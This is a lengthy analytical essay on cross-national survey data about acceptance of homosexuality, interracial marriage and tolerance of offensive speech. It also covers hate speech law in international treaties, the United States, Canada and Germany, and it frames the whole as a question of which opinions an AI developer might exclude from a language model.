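Recorded acceptance of homosexuality may depend partly on how people are interviewed. When Pew switched from telephone to face-to-face interviews in the Czech Republic, acceptance fell from 80 per cent in 2013 to 59 per cent in 2019. In Slovakia, where Pew made the same switch, it fell from 66 per cent in 2007 to 44 per cent. Poushter and Kent caution that the change of method may have affected the answers. But opinion may also have shifted, and in Italy a switch in the opposite direction made almost no difference.

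In the World Values Survey, Canadians answered online and Australians and Japanese by post, while Nigerians, Indonesians and Brazilians spoke to an interviewer, so some of the gap between those countries could come from the method. But the method can't explain the widest gaps, because Swedes also spoke to an interviewer, and 81 per cent of them called homosexuality justifiable, compared with 2 per cent of Nigerians.

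In Pew's survey, 37 per cent of Indians favoured acceptance of homosexuality, 37 per cent opposed it and 26 per cent gave no answer. A developer who drops the last group and rescales the rest will train her model to attribute firm views to people who gave none. This would make little difference in Nigeria, where only 2 per cent did not answer.

### An identity or a behaviour

Some people think of homosexuality as something a person is, like being Black or Jewish, and others as something a person does, like drinking. The survey's wording fits both views. The 10-point question introduces homosexuality as one of several "actions", along with bribery, divorce and cheating on taxes. The neighbour question names homosexuals as a group of people, but its list also includes ethnic outsiders and heavy drinkers.

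Cole and Geist (2023), in *Don't Be My Neighbor!*, use survey answers from six waves and 85 countries to infer whether people who reject homosexual neighbours are thinking of conduct or of a kind of person. One of their methods, factor analysis, finds the items that respondents tend to choose together. If people who reject homosexual neighbours mostly also reject drug addicts and heavy drinkers, they probably have conduct in mind. If they also reject immigrants and people of other races, they are more likely to be thinking of a kind of person.

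National totals give a rough hint of the same pattern. King's College London reports that 89 per cent of people in Nigeria would not want homosexual neighbours, close to the 91 per cent who object to drug addicts and the 77 per cent who object to heavy drinkers, but far above the 16 per cent who object to people of another race. In the United Kingdom, 4 per cent object to homosexuals, close to the figures for immigrants and people of another race, while 83 per cent object to drug addicts. The totals don't show which groups each respondent named together, so they don't establish how Nigerians or Britons classify homosexuality.

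Whether homosexuality is classed as conduct or as a characteristic matters for any rule that protects people from attack for their characteristics. A respondent who regards it as conduct can say that "never justifiable" condemns an act, as the same answer about bribery does, and nobody proposes to exclude the answer about bribery. A gay man who reads the answer about homosexuality will take it as a judgement on himself. A developer who removes that answer as prejudice has to reject the respondent's classification as well as his opinion, and that classification may be the usual one in countries like Nigeria or Indonesia.

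## How these attitudes have changed over decades

The share of Canadians who called homosexuality unjustifiable fell from 60 per cent in the early 1980s to 10 per cent between 2017 and 2022. In Nigeria, the share has hardly changed since the late 1990s. A developer today might therefore exclude some opinions that most people in the same country held a generation or two ago.

### Marriage between Black and white Americans

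The polling company Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people in 1958, when 4 per cent approved and 94 per cent disapproved. By 2021, 94 per cent approved, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021).

Carroll (2007), in *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages*, reports that approval of interracial marriage was 20 per cent in 1968, 36 per cent in 1978, 48 per cent in both 1991 and 1994, 64 per cent in 1997 and 77 per cent in 2007. Gallup changed the question's wording twice. It referred to "white and colored people" in 1958, then to "whites and non-whites" until 1978, and to Black and white people after that. The fastest rise, between 1994 and 1997, came after the second change.

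The US Supreme Court legalised interracial marriage nationwide in 1967, but a majority of Americans did not approve of it until 1997. In 1968, 56 per cent of Black Americans approved, compared with 17 per cent of white Americans.

### Same-sex relations and women's roles in the United States

Since 1973, the US General Social Survey has included a question, coded *homosex*, on whether "sexual relations between two adults of the same sex" are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. Among people who gave an answer, the unweighted share choosing "always wrong" was 73 per cent in 1973, 78 per cent in 1987, 59 per cent in 2000 and 27 per cent in 2021.

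*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) reports that the share of people answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018, with nearly all of the increase after 1990. Few people chose the middle options at either end of the period, and in 2021 those options made up only 11 per cent of answers. The country had therefore moved from one end of the scale towards the other without most people settling in between.

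Views on women's roles changed over a similar period. In the same survey, about two thirds of Americans in 1977 agreed that it is much better for everyone if the man works outside the home and the woman looks after the home and family. In 2018, about a quarter agreed.

### Countries that moved and countries that did not

The World Values Survey tracks attitudes to homosexuality outside the United States. The table shows the percentage of respondents in the "not justifiable" group (answers 1 to 3), as calculated by Equaldex. A dash marks a missing figure.

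| Country | 1981–84 | 1995–99 | 2017–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 60 | – | 10 |
| Japan | 61 | 53 | 15 |
| Mexico | 82 | 66 | 43 |
| Brazil | – | 64 | 33 |
| Nigeria | – | 91 | 94 |

Sweden changed earlier than the other countries. The share of Swedes calling homosexuality justifiable rose from 25 per cent in the early 1980s to 51 per cent in the late 1990s, and has since reached 81 per cent. In Japan, most of the change came after the late 1990s. The switch to online answers may make Canada's fall look slightly larger than it was.

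Attitudes can change differently in neighbouring countries. *Latin America over the rainbow* (Barrientos and Bahamondes, 2022) uses the same survey to compare six countries since about 1990. Acceptance rose steadily in four of them but changed little in Colombia. In Peru it rose and then fell back to about its earlier level. Even in Argentina, Chile and Brazil, the most accepting of the six, the average answer is only around 5 out of 10.

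### Whether the gap between countries has widened

*Public Attitudes Towards Homosexuality and Gay Rights Across Time and Countries* (Smith, Son and Kim, 2014), published by the Williams Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, was the broadest early comparison of these trends. According to its summary, people in 90 per cent of the countries surveyed had become more accepting of homosexuality over 20 years. That figure comes from one question, asked in 31 countries between 1991 and 2008. The share of countries becoming more accepting was lower on other questions in the full report: 82 per cent on homosexual neighbours, 67 per cent on whether homosexuality is always justifiable, and 55 per cent on Pew's question about acceptance by society.

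If almost every country is becoming more accepting, the gap between them grows only if the more accepting countries change faster. Smith and colleagues don't directly test whether they do, but find that formerly communist countries, which tend to be less accepting, changed more slowly. In the 31 countries asked, the share saying that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" rose by an average of 0.86 percentage points a year, compared with 0.42 points in the formerly communist countries.

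The figures for people under 35 suggest that acceptance grew fastest in countries that started in the middle of the range. Between 1991 and 2008, the share answering "not wrong at all" rose by about 30 points among young people in Norway and Ireland, from 37 and 20 per cent respectively. It rose by only 9 points in the Netherlands, the most accepting country, where 69 per cent had already given that answer and there was less room for an increase. In the Philippines, the least accepting country, it rose by 4 points from less than 3 per cent.

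Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured how far apart countries are in their values, using 406,185 World Values Survey interviews from 76 countries. They put each country's average answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of these averages for each question. Of the 40 questions they examined, countries diverged most on the one about homosexuality, where the standard deviation rose by 141 per cent between the first survey wave and the last.

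That figure probably overstates the change. Jackson and Medvedev compared 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the last, and adding very unaccepting countries would increase the spread even if nobody changed their mind. They therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Across all 40 questions together, these countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not differ significantly in spread between the 2000s and the 2010s. The evidence that the gap widened up to the 2000s is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is still growing.

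The gap in attitudes between places can widen without any of them becoming less accepting. Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada with Hong Kong, where income per person rose similarly. Between 2000 and 2020, average acceptance rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Averages for Asia and Africa stayed roughly stable while those for Europe, Oceania and the Americas rose.

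The gap between countries on homosexuality could still close. In Gallup's polls on interracial marriage, the difference in approval between Americans under 30 and those aged 50 and over grew from 37 points in 1991 to 42 in 2002, then shrank to 7 by 2021 as approval rose among older people. Countries may follow the same pattern, but the stable averages in Asia and Africa show little sign of it so far.

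### Changed minds and new generations

Public opinion can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Demographers call the second process cohort replacement, where a cohort is a group of people born in the same period.

In a hypothetical country of 50 older and 50 younger adults, 10 of the older adults and 30 of the younger ones approve of same-sex relations, so national approval is 40 per cent. Over the next 30 years, the older group dies and is replaced by 50 new adults, 40 of whom approve. Approval rises to 70 per cent without anyone changing their mind. If instead nobody died but a campaign persuaded 15 people in each of the original groups, approval would also reach 70 per cent, and this could happen in five years.

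Surveys can distinguish generational replacement from people changing their minds by following people born in the same years. In the first case, 60 per cent of the original younger group approve at both dates. In the second, the group's approval rises from 60 to 90 per cent.

Kranjac and Wagmiller apply this idea to the General Social Survey by fitting a straight-line equation to the answers:

acceptance = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

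The number b is the yearly rise in acceptance among people born at the same time, and c is the rise from one birth year to the next. Multiplying b by the 45 years from 1973 to 2018 gives the contribution of changed minds, 27 points. Multiplying c by the increase in respondents' average birth year gives the contribution of replacement, 17 points. Changed minds account for 58 per cent of the total rise and replacement for 37 per cent, with a small remainder that the straight lines don't capture.

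From 1973 to 1991, generational replacement added about 5 points, but people already in the population became less accepting by about the same amount, so the national figure barely moved. From 2002 to 2018, people changing their minds added 21 points and generational replacement added 8. The method can't separate the effects of growing older from those of living through a particular period, so either could explain why people became less accepting between 1973 and 1991.

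Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, attribute more of the change to younger generations replacing older ones. They studied 56 World Values Survey questions in eight countries and found that most attitudes hardly changed in four decades. Views on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed most consistently. In the United States, a model that used only birth year explained about 67 per cent as much of the variation in answers as one that also let each cohort's answers change over time. In Sweden, cohort replacement and change within cohorts contributed about equally.

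Their measure probably overstates how much of the change comes from cohort replacement. Someone born in 1995 appears only in recent surveys, when people of every age are more accepting, so a model that includes only birth year will attribute some of the general change to the cohort. Kranjac and Wagmiller's method includes both birth year and survey year, so it is the better guide to how fast opinion can change.

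Gallup's polls on interracial marriage show that many people changed their minds. In 2021, 91 per cent of people aged 50 or over approved of it. These people were all at least 20 in 1991, when the most approving age group was people under 30, at 64 per cent. If nobody had changed their mind, no more than about 64 per cent of the over-50s would have approved in 2021. Attitudes also changed as younger generations replaced older ones, and Smith and colleagues credit this with much of the growth in support for racial equality since the 1950s. Both processes contributed substantially to changing views of women's roles in the 1970s and 1980s.

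Public opinion changes slowly when it shifts only because younger generations replace older ones. *Societies change their minds faster than people do* (The Economist, 2019) gives an example that comes close to this. In 1972, 42 per cent of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries. About a quarter did 47 years later, a fall of roughly a third of a percentage point a year, while views within each birth cohort stayed almost the same. Acceptance of same-sex relations rose by 1.9 points a year after 2004, as younger generations replaced older ones and individuals also became more accepting.

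### Recent falls in acceptance

Acceptance of same-sex relationships has fallen in the United States since 2022. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of respondents favoured legal same-sex marriage in May 2026, down from 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. The share calling gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 per cent in 2022 to 64 per cent in 2023, and was 62 per cent in 2026.

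The fall is concentrated among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage dropped from 55 to 37 per cent between 2022 and 2026, while Democrats' support stayed at 87 per cent. Some accepting Republicans may have left the party, which would lower the Republican figure without anyone changing their mind. But some people must have changed their minds, because support also fell nationally, which people leaving the party can't explain. Generational replacement can't explain it either, because four years is too short and the incoming generation is more accepting than the one it replaces.

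The General Social Survey also shows this trend, though less strongly. Downey's *Sexual morality* follows the data to 2024 and finds that opposition to same-sex relations has risen a little since 2020, after falling by almost 50 points in 30 years.

These changes are large enough to conclude that the long rise has stopped. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people for such polls, so chance could produce a difference of around five points between two of them. Moral acceptance of same-sex relations fell by nine points and has not recovered since. But that fall reversed less than a third of the 31-point rise between 2001 and 2022, and support for same-sex marriage has lost only 6 of the 44 points it had gained since 1996. The word "reversal" fits Republicans better, since their views on the morality of same-sex relations are back where they were between 2005 and 2014.

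A few years of declining acceptance predict little about later attitudes. The share of respondents answering "always wrong" rose by about five points between 1973 and 1987, and then the fastest liberalisation in the survey's record began.

Attitudes have also hardened in other countries. In Russia, 9 per cent of people under 35 said in 1991 that same-sex relations were not wrong at all. By 2008, when that generation was aged 35 to 51, the share was 5 per cent. Russia was the only country where Smith and colleagues found a decline in every cohort they could follow on that question. Yet 16 per cent of the new generation of young Russians gave the accepting answer, so generational replacement was raising acceptance while the older cohorts became less accepting. The shares are small and each could be off by a few points, but they fell in all the cohorts followed.

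### Moral progress or only change

Many people would call the change in American opinion on interracial marriage moral progress, meaning that the later opinion is better as well as newer. One argument for this is that people who drop a low opinion of a group after getting to know its members may have corrected a mistake. Kranjac and Wagmiller give growing contact with openly gay people as a likely reason for the change in attitudes to same-sex relations, along with a shift in public debate from religion towards civil rights.

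A sceptic can explain the same surveys without assuming that anyone learned anything. People may adopt the views of their party, their television programmes or their friends, and would have changed their minds in the other direction if those influences had. Any trend also looks like progress to people who hold the opinions that became more common. In 1958, the 94 per cent who disapproved of interracial marriage could have seen a rise in disapproval as an improvement.

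Over 50 years, Americans' opposition to extramarital sex has barely changed, while opposition to premarital and same-sex relations has fallen a great deal. Downey conjectures that objections based on immediate harm, such as the pain of betrayal, may last longer than those based on religion or social norms. If so, the change would look less arbitrary, because people would have kept the objections based on harm to someone. But the survey doesn't record respondents' reasons, and someone who answered "always wrong" in 1973 may well have believed that homosexuality harmed families.

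Surveys can show how fast and in which direction opinion changed, and whether people changed their minds or a new generation replaced them. They also show that acceptance has stalled or fallen in several places, which is evidence against automatic progress. They can't show that the later opinion is better, because the size of a majority is not evidence that it is right. A developer who calls the majority view of 1958 prejudiced might, by the same standard, have to condemn some majority views of today.

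## Which opinions the public would bar from being expressed

A developer could exclude the views that most people in a country want kept out of public life, instead of deciding for herself which views are prejudiced. She would then need to know how many people would stop others from expressing each view.

### Stouffer's questions and the least-liked group

Almost everyone supports free speech in principle, so asking people about the principle reveals little. In a study published in 1955, the American sociologist Samuel Stouffer instead asked whether specific kinds of people should be allowed to give a speech in the respondent's community or teach in a college, and whether the public library should keep their books. The speakers were an opponent of religion, someone who wanted the government to own the railways and big industries, and an admitted communist.

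The US General Social Survey adopted these questions in 1972. According to Heterodox Academy, an American group that promotes open debate in universities, the survey added "a man who admits that he is a homosexual" to the list of speakers in 1973. In 1976 it added a speaker who believes that Black people are genetically inferior and another who wants to abolish elections and let the military rule.

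A weakness of Stouffer's method is that a person who likes communists needs no tolerance to let one speak. In the late 1970s the political scientists John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus therefore asked each respondent to name the group they liked least, and then asked what its members should be allowed to do. A conservative might name communists and a liberal the Ku Klux Klan, but both had to decide about people they disliked.

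Chong, Citrin and Levy recount in *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* that studies using Stouffer's questions found tolerance growing steadily, while those asking people about the groups they liked least found less growth. As Americans came to fear communists less, they became more willing to let them speak, but they remained intolerant of other groups they saw as threats.

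A developer needs to know how people treat a particular opinion. The least-liked method doesn't show this, because each respondent has a different group in mind. Stouffer's questions do, but a rise in the share of people who would let someone speak may only mean that people have stopped disliking the speaker. Chong and colleagues leave the gay speaker out of their analysis for this reason. Most Americans, including conservatives, now accept gay people, so asking whether they would let a gay person speak no longer tests their tolerance.

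### Racist speakers in the United States

For each kind of speaker, Chong and colleagues average the answers to the three questions into a score from 0 (allow nothing) to 1 (allow the speech, the teaching and the book). They combine communists and atheists into one score. The table shows the scores for 1976 and 2018.

| Respondents | Racist, 1976 | Racist, 2018 | Supporter of military rule, 1976 | Supporter of military rule, 2018 | Communist or atheist, 1976 | Communist or atheist, 2018 |
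|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Under 40 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 40 and over | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Liberals | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Conservatives | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| College graduates | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Non-graduates | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

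Tolerance of all these speakers rose together until about 1990. It then kept rising for communists, atheists and supporters of military rule. For racists it levelled off, then began to fall in the early 2000s, which is why their 1976 and 2018 scores are so close.

Young people, liberals and graduates, who used to be the most tolerant groups, became much less willing to let a racist speak, while conservatives and non-graduates hardly changed. Generational replacement accounts for most of the fall. Americans born after the baby boom are less tolerant of racist speech than those born earlier, and tolerance within each birth cohort changed little over the years. If this pattern continues, tolerance of racist speakers will keep falling as older people die.

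Chong and colleagues attribute the change to a new argument that racist speech damages equality. They think it spread from universities and the media to the people most exposed to it and most inclined to agree. In older generations, Americans who favoured racial equality were more willing than others to let a racist speak, but in younger generations they are less willing. This pattern fits the explanation, but they did not observe the argument spreading.

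Graduates' tolerance of communists and atheists has not fallen since 1976, so the change can't be due to graduates becoming less tolerant in general as they went from being a small elite to a more ordinary group.

Other evidence suggests that the change goes beyond belief in Black inferiority. In the late 1970s, 56 per cent of Americans said that a humour magazine ridiculing Black people, women or other minorities should have the same right to print as any other magazine. In 2021, Chong and colleagues found that only 37 per cent said so. Over the same period, the share who would let a group advertise in a newspaper in favour of war against another country rose from 26 to 39 per cent. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but sampling alone cannot easily explain why one share fell while the other rose.

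In an experiment within the 2021 survey, respondents judged different kinds of unpopular speech, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Liberals scored 0.44 for speech offensive to minorities and 0.65 for left-wing speech, such as a magazine mocking military veterans. Conservatives scored 0.73 and 0.46. A developer who consults the public may therefore receive nearly opposite lists of what to exclude, even within one country.

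People also object to opinions expressed without slurs. In two experiments in 2016 and 2020, Chong and colleagues told Californian voters that a public university had invited a speaker and that some people wanted to stop the speech. One speaker held that women who accuse men of sexual harassment should not automatically be believed, and another that many Islamic beliefs are incompatible with democratic values. For each of the moderate speakers, at most 61 per cent of voters would allow the speech. Some of the rest were unsure, and withdrawing an invitation is much milder than a legal ban. Still, a developer who excluded every opinion that a large minority of Californians objected to would remove much ordinary political argument.

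### What people in different countries would allow

*Global Support for Principle of Free Expression* (Wike and Simmons, 2015) contains the widest comparison of attitudes to offensive speech before 2020. The Pew Research Center interviewed 40,786 adults in 38 countries in April and May 2015. It asked them whether people should be able to make certain kinds of statements publicly, or whether the government should be able to prevent such statements in some circumstances.

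In the median country, 80 per cent of respondents would allow criticism of the government, but only 35 per cent would allow statements offensive to minorities, and 35 per cent would allow statements offensive to their own religion. Americans were the most willing to allow statements offensive to minorities, at 67 per cent, followed by Tanzanians at 66 per cent and Mexicans at 65 per cent. The share was 27 per cent in Germany and 1 per cent in Lebanon.

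The likely targets of offensive statements are less willing to allow them than other people are, a difference that national figures don't show. Among Americans, 72 per cent of white people would allow statements offensive to minorities, compared with 57 per cent of others. In Israel, the shares were 39 per cent of Jews and 15 per cent of Arabs. A developer who keeps an insult because most people in a country tolerate it is therefore relying mainly on the views of people it isn't aimed at.

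*Who Cares about Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan 2021) repeated several of Pew's questions for the Danish think tank Justitia and also asked whether people should be able to express support for homosexual relationships. The polling company YouGov and its partners ran the survey online in 33 countries in February 2021, with about 1,500 respondents in most of them. The table shows the percentage who would allow each kind of statement. A dash means Pew did not survey the country.

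| Country | Offensive to minorities, Pew 2015 | Offensive to minorities, 2021 | Offensive to own religion, 2021 | Supporting homosexual relationships, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | – | 74 | 81 | 84 |
| United States | 67 | 66 | 78 | 85 |
| Japan | 14 | 62 | 69 | 88 |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 45 | 63 | 90 |
| Taiwan | – | 40 | 71 | 87 |
| Russia | 26 | 36 | 29 | 36 |
| Germany | 27 | 34 | 53 | 87 |
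| Egypt | – | 34 | 28 | 30 |
| Indonesia | 23 | 27 | 26 | 40 |
| Nigeria | 31 | 27 | 34 | 32 |

Japan's rise from 14 to 62 per cent is probably due partly to a difference in survey methods. Pew interviewed people by telephone or face to face, whereas the 2021 respondents were volunteers from online panels. Across the countries in both surveys, the average change was less than one point. Online panels may also miss poorer and less educated people in countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia, so the figures there are less certain than those for Germany.

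Subject to that caution, 32 per cent of Nigerians would let people speak in support of homosexual relationships, although in the World Values Survey 94 per cent call homosexuality unjustifiable. If the two samples are comparable, at least a quarter of Nigerians would let others express a view they reject themselves.

### How one rule removes opposite opinions

Suppose a developer bars her model from expressing anything that most people in the reference population would let their government prevent. If the reference population is German, this rule removes statements offensive to minorities but keeps statements in support of same-sex relationships. If she also counts "homosexuality is never justifiable" as offensive to a minority, the model can give the answer that accepts homosexuality but not the one that condemns it.

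In Egypt, the rule removes the answer that homosexuality is acceptable, because only 30 per cent would allow people to express it. The rule may not remove the answer that homosexuality is never justifiable, because the survey question does not specify which minorities it refers to, and Egyptian respondents may well have thought of Christians rather than gay people. A model for Egypt could then give users the second answer but not the first. In the United States, the same rule removes neither answer.

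In eight of the 33 countries, including Russia, Kenya, Pakistan and Malaysia, fewer than half of respondents would allow speech supporting homosexual relationships, and fewer than half would allow speech offending minorities. Most Egyptians would also restrict both, and Egypt was the only country where fewer people would allow speech supporting homosexual relationships than speech offending minorities, by a gap of four points. Most Germans would restrict only speech that offends minorities.

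Groups within a country can also disagree about which opinions to allow. Skaaning and Krishnarajan found that women in most countries are less willing than men to allow statements that offend minorities, but more willing to allow statements that support homosexual relationships. They suggest that both answers express a wish to protect disadvantaged groups.

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research centre at Vanderbilt University, repeated the survey in October 2024, with Chile and Jordan replacing Egypt and Russia. Tolerance of sensitive statements stayed stable on most issues in most countries. But in India, Lebanon, South Africa, Mexico and the United States, more people than in 2021 would let the government prevent speech approving of homosexual relationships.

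In the United States, support for allowing such speech fell most among people aged 18 to 34. NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* reports a drop of 20 percentage points in this group, whose support was 79 per cent in 2021. Young Americans' support for allowing insults to the flag also fell, from 71 to 43 per cent, so they may have turned against controversial speech in general more than against gay people.

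### Whether survey answers predict support for bans

People may answer such questions lightly and not support an actual ban, which is a sound objection to questions about free speech in the abstract. In Turkey, 95 per cent of the 2021 respondents said it was important that people can say what they want without censorship, but only 27 per cent would allow statements offensive to minorities. Abstract answers are still somewhat informative. Wike and Simmons report that 60 per cent of Americans who call free speech very important would allow sexually explicit statements in public, compared with 31 per cent of other Americans.

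Questions about particular kinds of speech come closer to measuring support for a ban, but their wording makes it easy to favour restriction. Someone who wants the police to stop a man shouting insults outside a mosque, but would allow the same insults in a book, can truthfully say that the government should be able to act "in some circumstances". Support for a general ban is therefore probably lower than these surveys suggest. Yet in the 2021 American survey, 37 per cent endorsed a definite penalty, agreeing that the humour magazine should lose its mailing privileges, which the US constitution would not permit.

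Respondents may also give the answer they think others approve of. Skaaning and Krishnarajan checked for this with a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so no one has to reveal an opinion on the sensitive statement. Some respondents receive a list that includes that statement and others receive a list without it. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it.

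By this measure, tolerance of criticism of one's own religion was higher than in direct answers by 36 points in Russia, 22 in Turkey and 17 in the United Kingdom. In Hungary it was 28 points lower. Errors of this size could turn an apparent majority for restriction into a minority. Skaaning and Krishnarajan ran no such experiment on offence to minorities or support for homosexual relationships, so the true figures for those could be higher or lower than the table shows.

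Survey answers also depend on wording. In another experiment, Skaaning and Krishnarajan told some respondents that fake news is widespread on social media and others that social media widely repress free speech. In every country, support for regulating social media was lower in the group told about repression, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Public support for free speech tends to be higher in countries that have more of it. Skaaning and Krishnarajan combined answers to eight questions into an index of support and found a correlation of 0.55 with expert ratings of freedom of expression in each country. Differences in support therefore account statistically for about 30 per cent of the differences in freedom. Hungarians are among the strongest supporters of free speech but have less of it than their answers would predict, while Kenyans have more than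 theirs would predict. The correlation doesn't show that public opinion produces the law, because people may come to approve of a restrictive law by living under it.

None of these surveys recorded how people voted on a particular ban. A developer can use them to identify opinions that many people would restrict, but a narrow majority for restriction is weak evidence that the public wants a ban.

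### Speech produced by a machine

Stouffer's questions and their successors concern human speakers, who have a right to speak that a language model lacks. The Future of Free Speech also asked about generative AI in its 2024 survey, and found widespread scepticism about using AI tools to create offensive content and strong support for restrictions by both governments and technology companies. Larger shares of people wanted no regulation, or regulation only by the companies, for social media than for AI.

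A developer who judged by what people tolerate from human speakers would therefore probably overestimate what they will accept from a model. But writing an insult on request differs from giving a survey answer as often as the population gives it. Someone who objects to a chatbot that mocks minorities might still accept one that reproduces the country's range of opinion, especially if it reports prejudiced views without expressing them.

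## Hate speech law in different countries

A developer could use the law instead of surveys to decide which opinions to exclude, but the result would depend on which country's law she chose. A leaflet condemning homosexuality can be lawful in Chicago and criminal in Helsinki, while a leaflet defending it is illegal in Moscow.

### What international law requires

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that most states have joined, protects holding an opinion more strongly than expressing it. Article 19(1) gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and lists no exceptions. Article 19(3) lets states restrict expression by law when necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious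 hatred" when it amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

Article 20(2) doesn't mention sex or sexual orientation. States may ban incitement against women or gay people to protect the rights of others, but the article doesn't expressly oblige them to. Governments can cite the word "morals" in article 19(3) to argue for restricting speech in favour of gay people.

The United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) goes further on race. Article 4 requires states to make it a crime to spread ideas based on racial superiority or hatred, even if the speaker incites nobody. States must do this with "due regard" to other rights, including freedom of expression, and governments disagree about how much leeway this gives them. The United States ratified the convention but refused any obligation to restrict speech that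 its constitution protects. The United Kingdom accepts a duty to pass new laws only as far as it considers them necessary and compatible with free expression.

In October 2012, experts meeting in Morocco adopted guidance on applying article 20, the Rabat Plan of Action, which appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). OHCHR is the UN's human rights office. The plan proposes that courts consider six things before treating a statement as a crime:

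- the social and political context at the time
- the speaker's standing with the audience
- the speaker's intent, since negligence and recklessness are not enough
- the content and form, including how provocative and direct the speech was
- its extent, such as how many people it reached and whether they could act on it
- the likelihood of harm, meaning a reasonable probability that the speech would lead to action against the group

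According to *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page guide to the plan, a statement must meet all six conditions to be a crime. The Rabat test guides courts but doesn't bind them.

It is also hard to apply to a language model. A chatbot with millions of users easily meets the condition on extent, but a model that gives a prejudiced answer as often as the population does has no evident intent to promote hatred. A court would therefore have to look for intent in the person who built, deployed or prompted the model.

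### The United States

American law once allowed states to punish insults against groups. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a 200-dollar fine for Joseph Beauharnais, president of the White Circle League. He had organised the distribution of leaflets in Chicago that accused Black people of rape, robbery and other crimes and called on the city to stop their "encroachment" on white neighbourhoods. The leaflets broke a 1917 Illinois law against publications that attributed "depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" to people of any race, colour, creed or religion and exposed them to contempt.

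The majority reasoned that a state could punish someone who falsely called an individual a rapist or a robber, because the constitution did not protect libel. The state could therefore punish the same accusation against a defined group, unless the restriction had nothing to do with public peace and well-being. Illinois had a history of race riots, so the majority considered its law relevant to public peace. Because libel was unprotected, prosecutors didn't have to show that the leaflet created a clear and present danger.

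Four of the nine justices dissented, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Beauharnais v. Illinois* concludes that later decisions may have left the ruling with little force. The most important is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader under an Ohio law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. Under the test quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it, which rules out punishing a general call for violence at some later date.

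In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the US Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on displaying burning crosses and other symbols that arouse anger on grounds such as race or religion. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), it protected members of a Kansas church who had picketed a soldier's funeral with signs abusing gay people. States can still punish genuine threats of violence.

### Canada

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression but permits reasonable limits. If a court finds that a law limits expression, the government must show that the law has an important aim, serves that aim, restricts speech as little as reasonably possible and does more good than harm.

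In *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada applied this test to the case of an Alberta teacher who had taught his pupils that Jews were treacherous. By four votes to three, it upheld the law against wilfully promoting hatred against an identifiable group. The law does not cover private conversation, and the accused can plead truth or a religious opinion expressed in good faith. Parliament added sexual orientation to the protected characteristics in 2004.

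In *Saskatchewan v. Whatcott* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on four flyers against homosexuality under a provincial human rights code, which leads to orders and compensation, not prison. The court defined hatred as extreme feelings of detestation and vilification, judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable person, and didn't require proof of intent. It struck out the part of the code that covered speech that merely ridicules or belittles people. It found that two of the flyers broke the law because they portrayed gay men as a danger to children and called for discrimination against them. It found the other two offensive but lawful.

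In September 2025, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-9, which proposed to define hatred in the Criminal Code and to punish people who publicly display certain symbols to promote hatred. In December 2025, a parliamentary committee voted to amend the bill to remove the religious-opinion defence. Without that defence, a preacher on trial would have to rely mainly on the high threshold for hatred and the prosecution's need to prove intent.

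### Germany and the European Court of Human Rights

Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred with three months to five years in prison. It protects national, racial, religious and ethnic groups and other "sections of the population", which can include gay people. A prosecutor must prove that the speaker stirred up hatred, called for violent or arbitrary measures, or attacked people's human dignity by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming them. The speech must also be liable to disturb the public peace.

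Under section 130 of the German Criminal Code, a speaker attacks human dignity only by denying that members of a group are entitled to live as equals, so an ordinary insult doesn't qualify. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also requires judges to rule out plausible lawful readings of a statement before they convict. Other parts of section 130 cover speech about Nazi crimes, including Holocaust denial.

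The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether a state that punished a speaker violated the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state must show that the punishment had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society.

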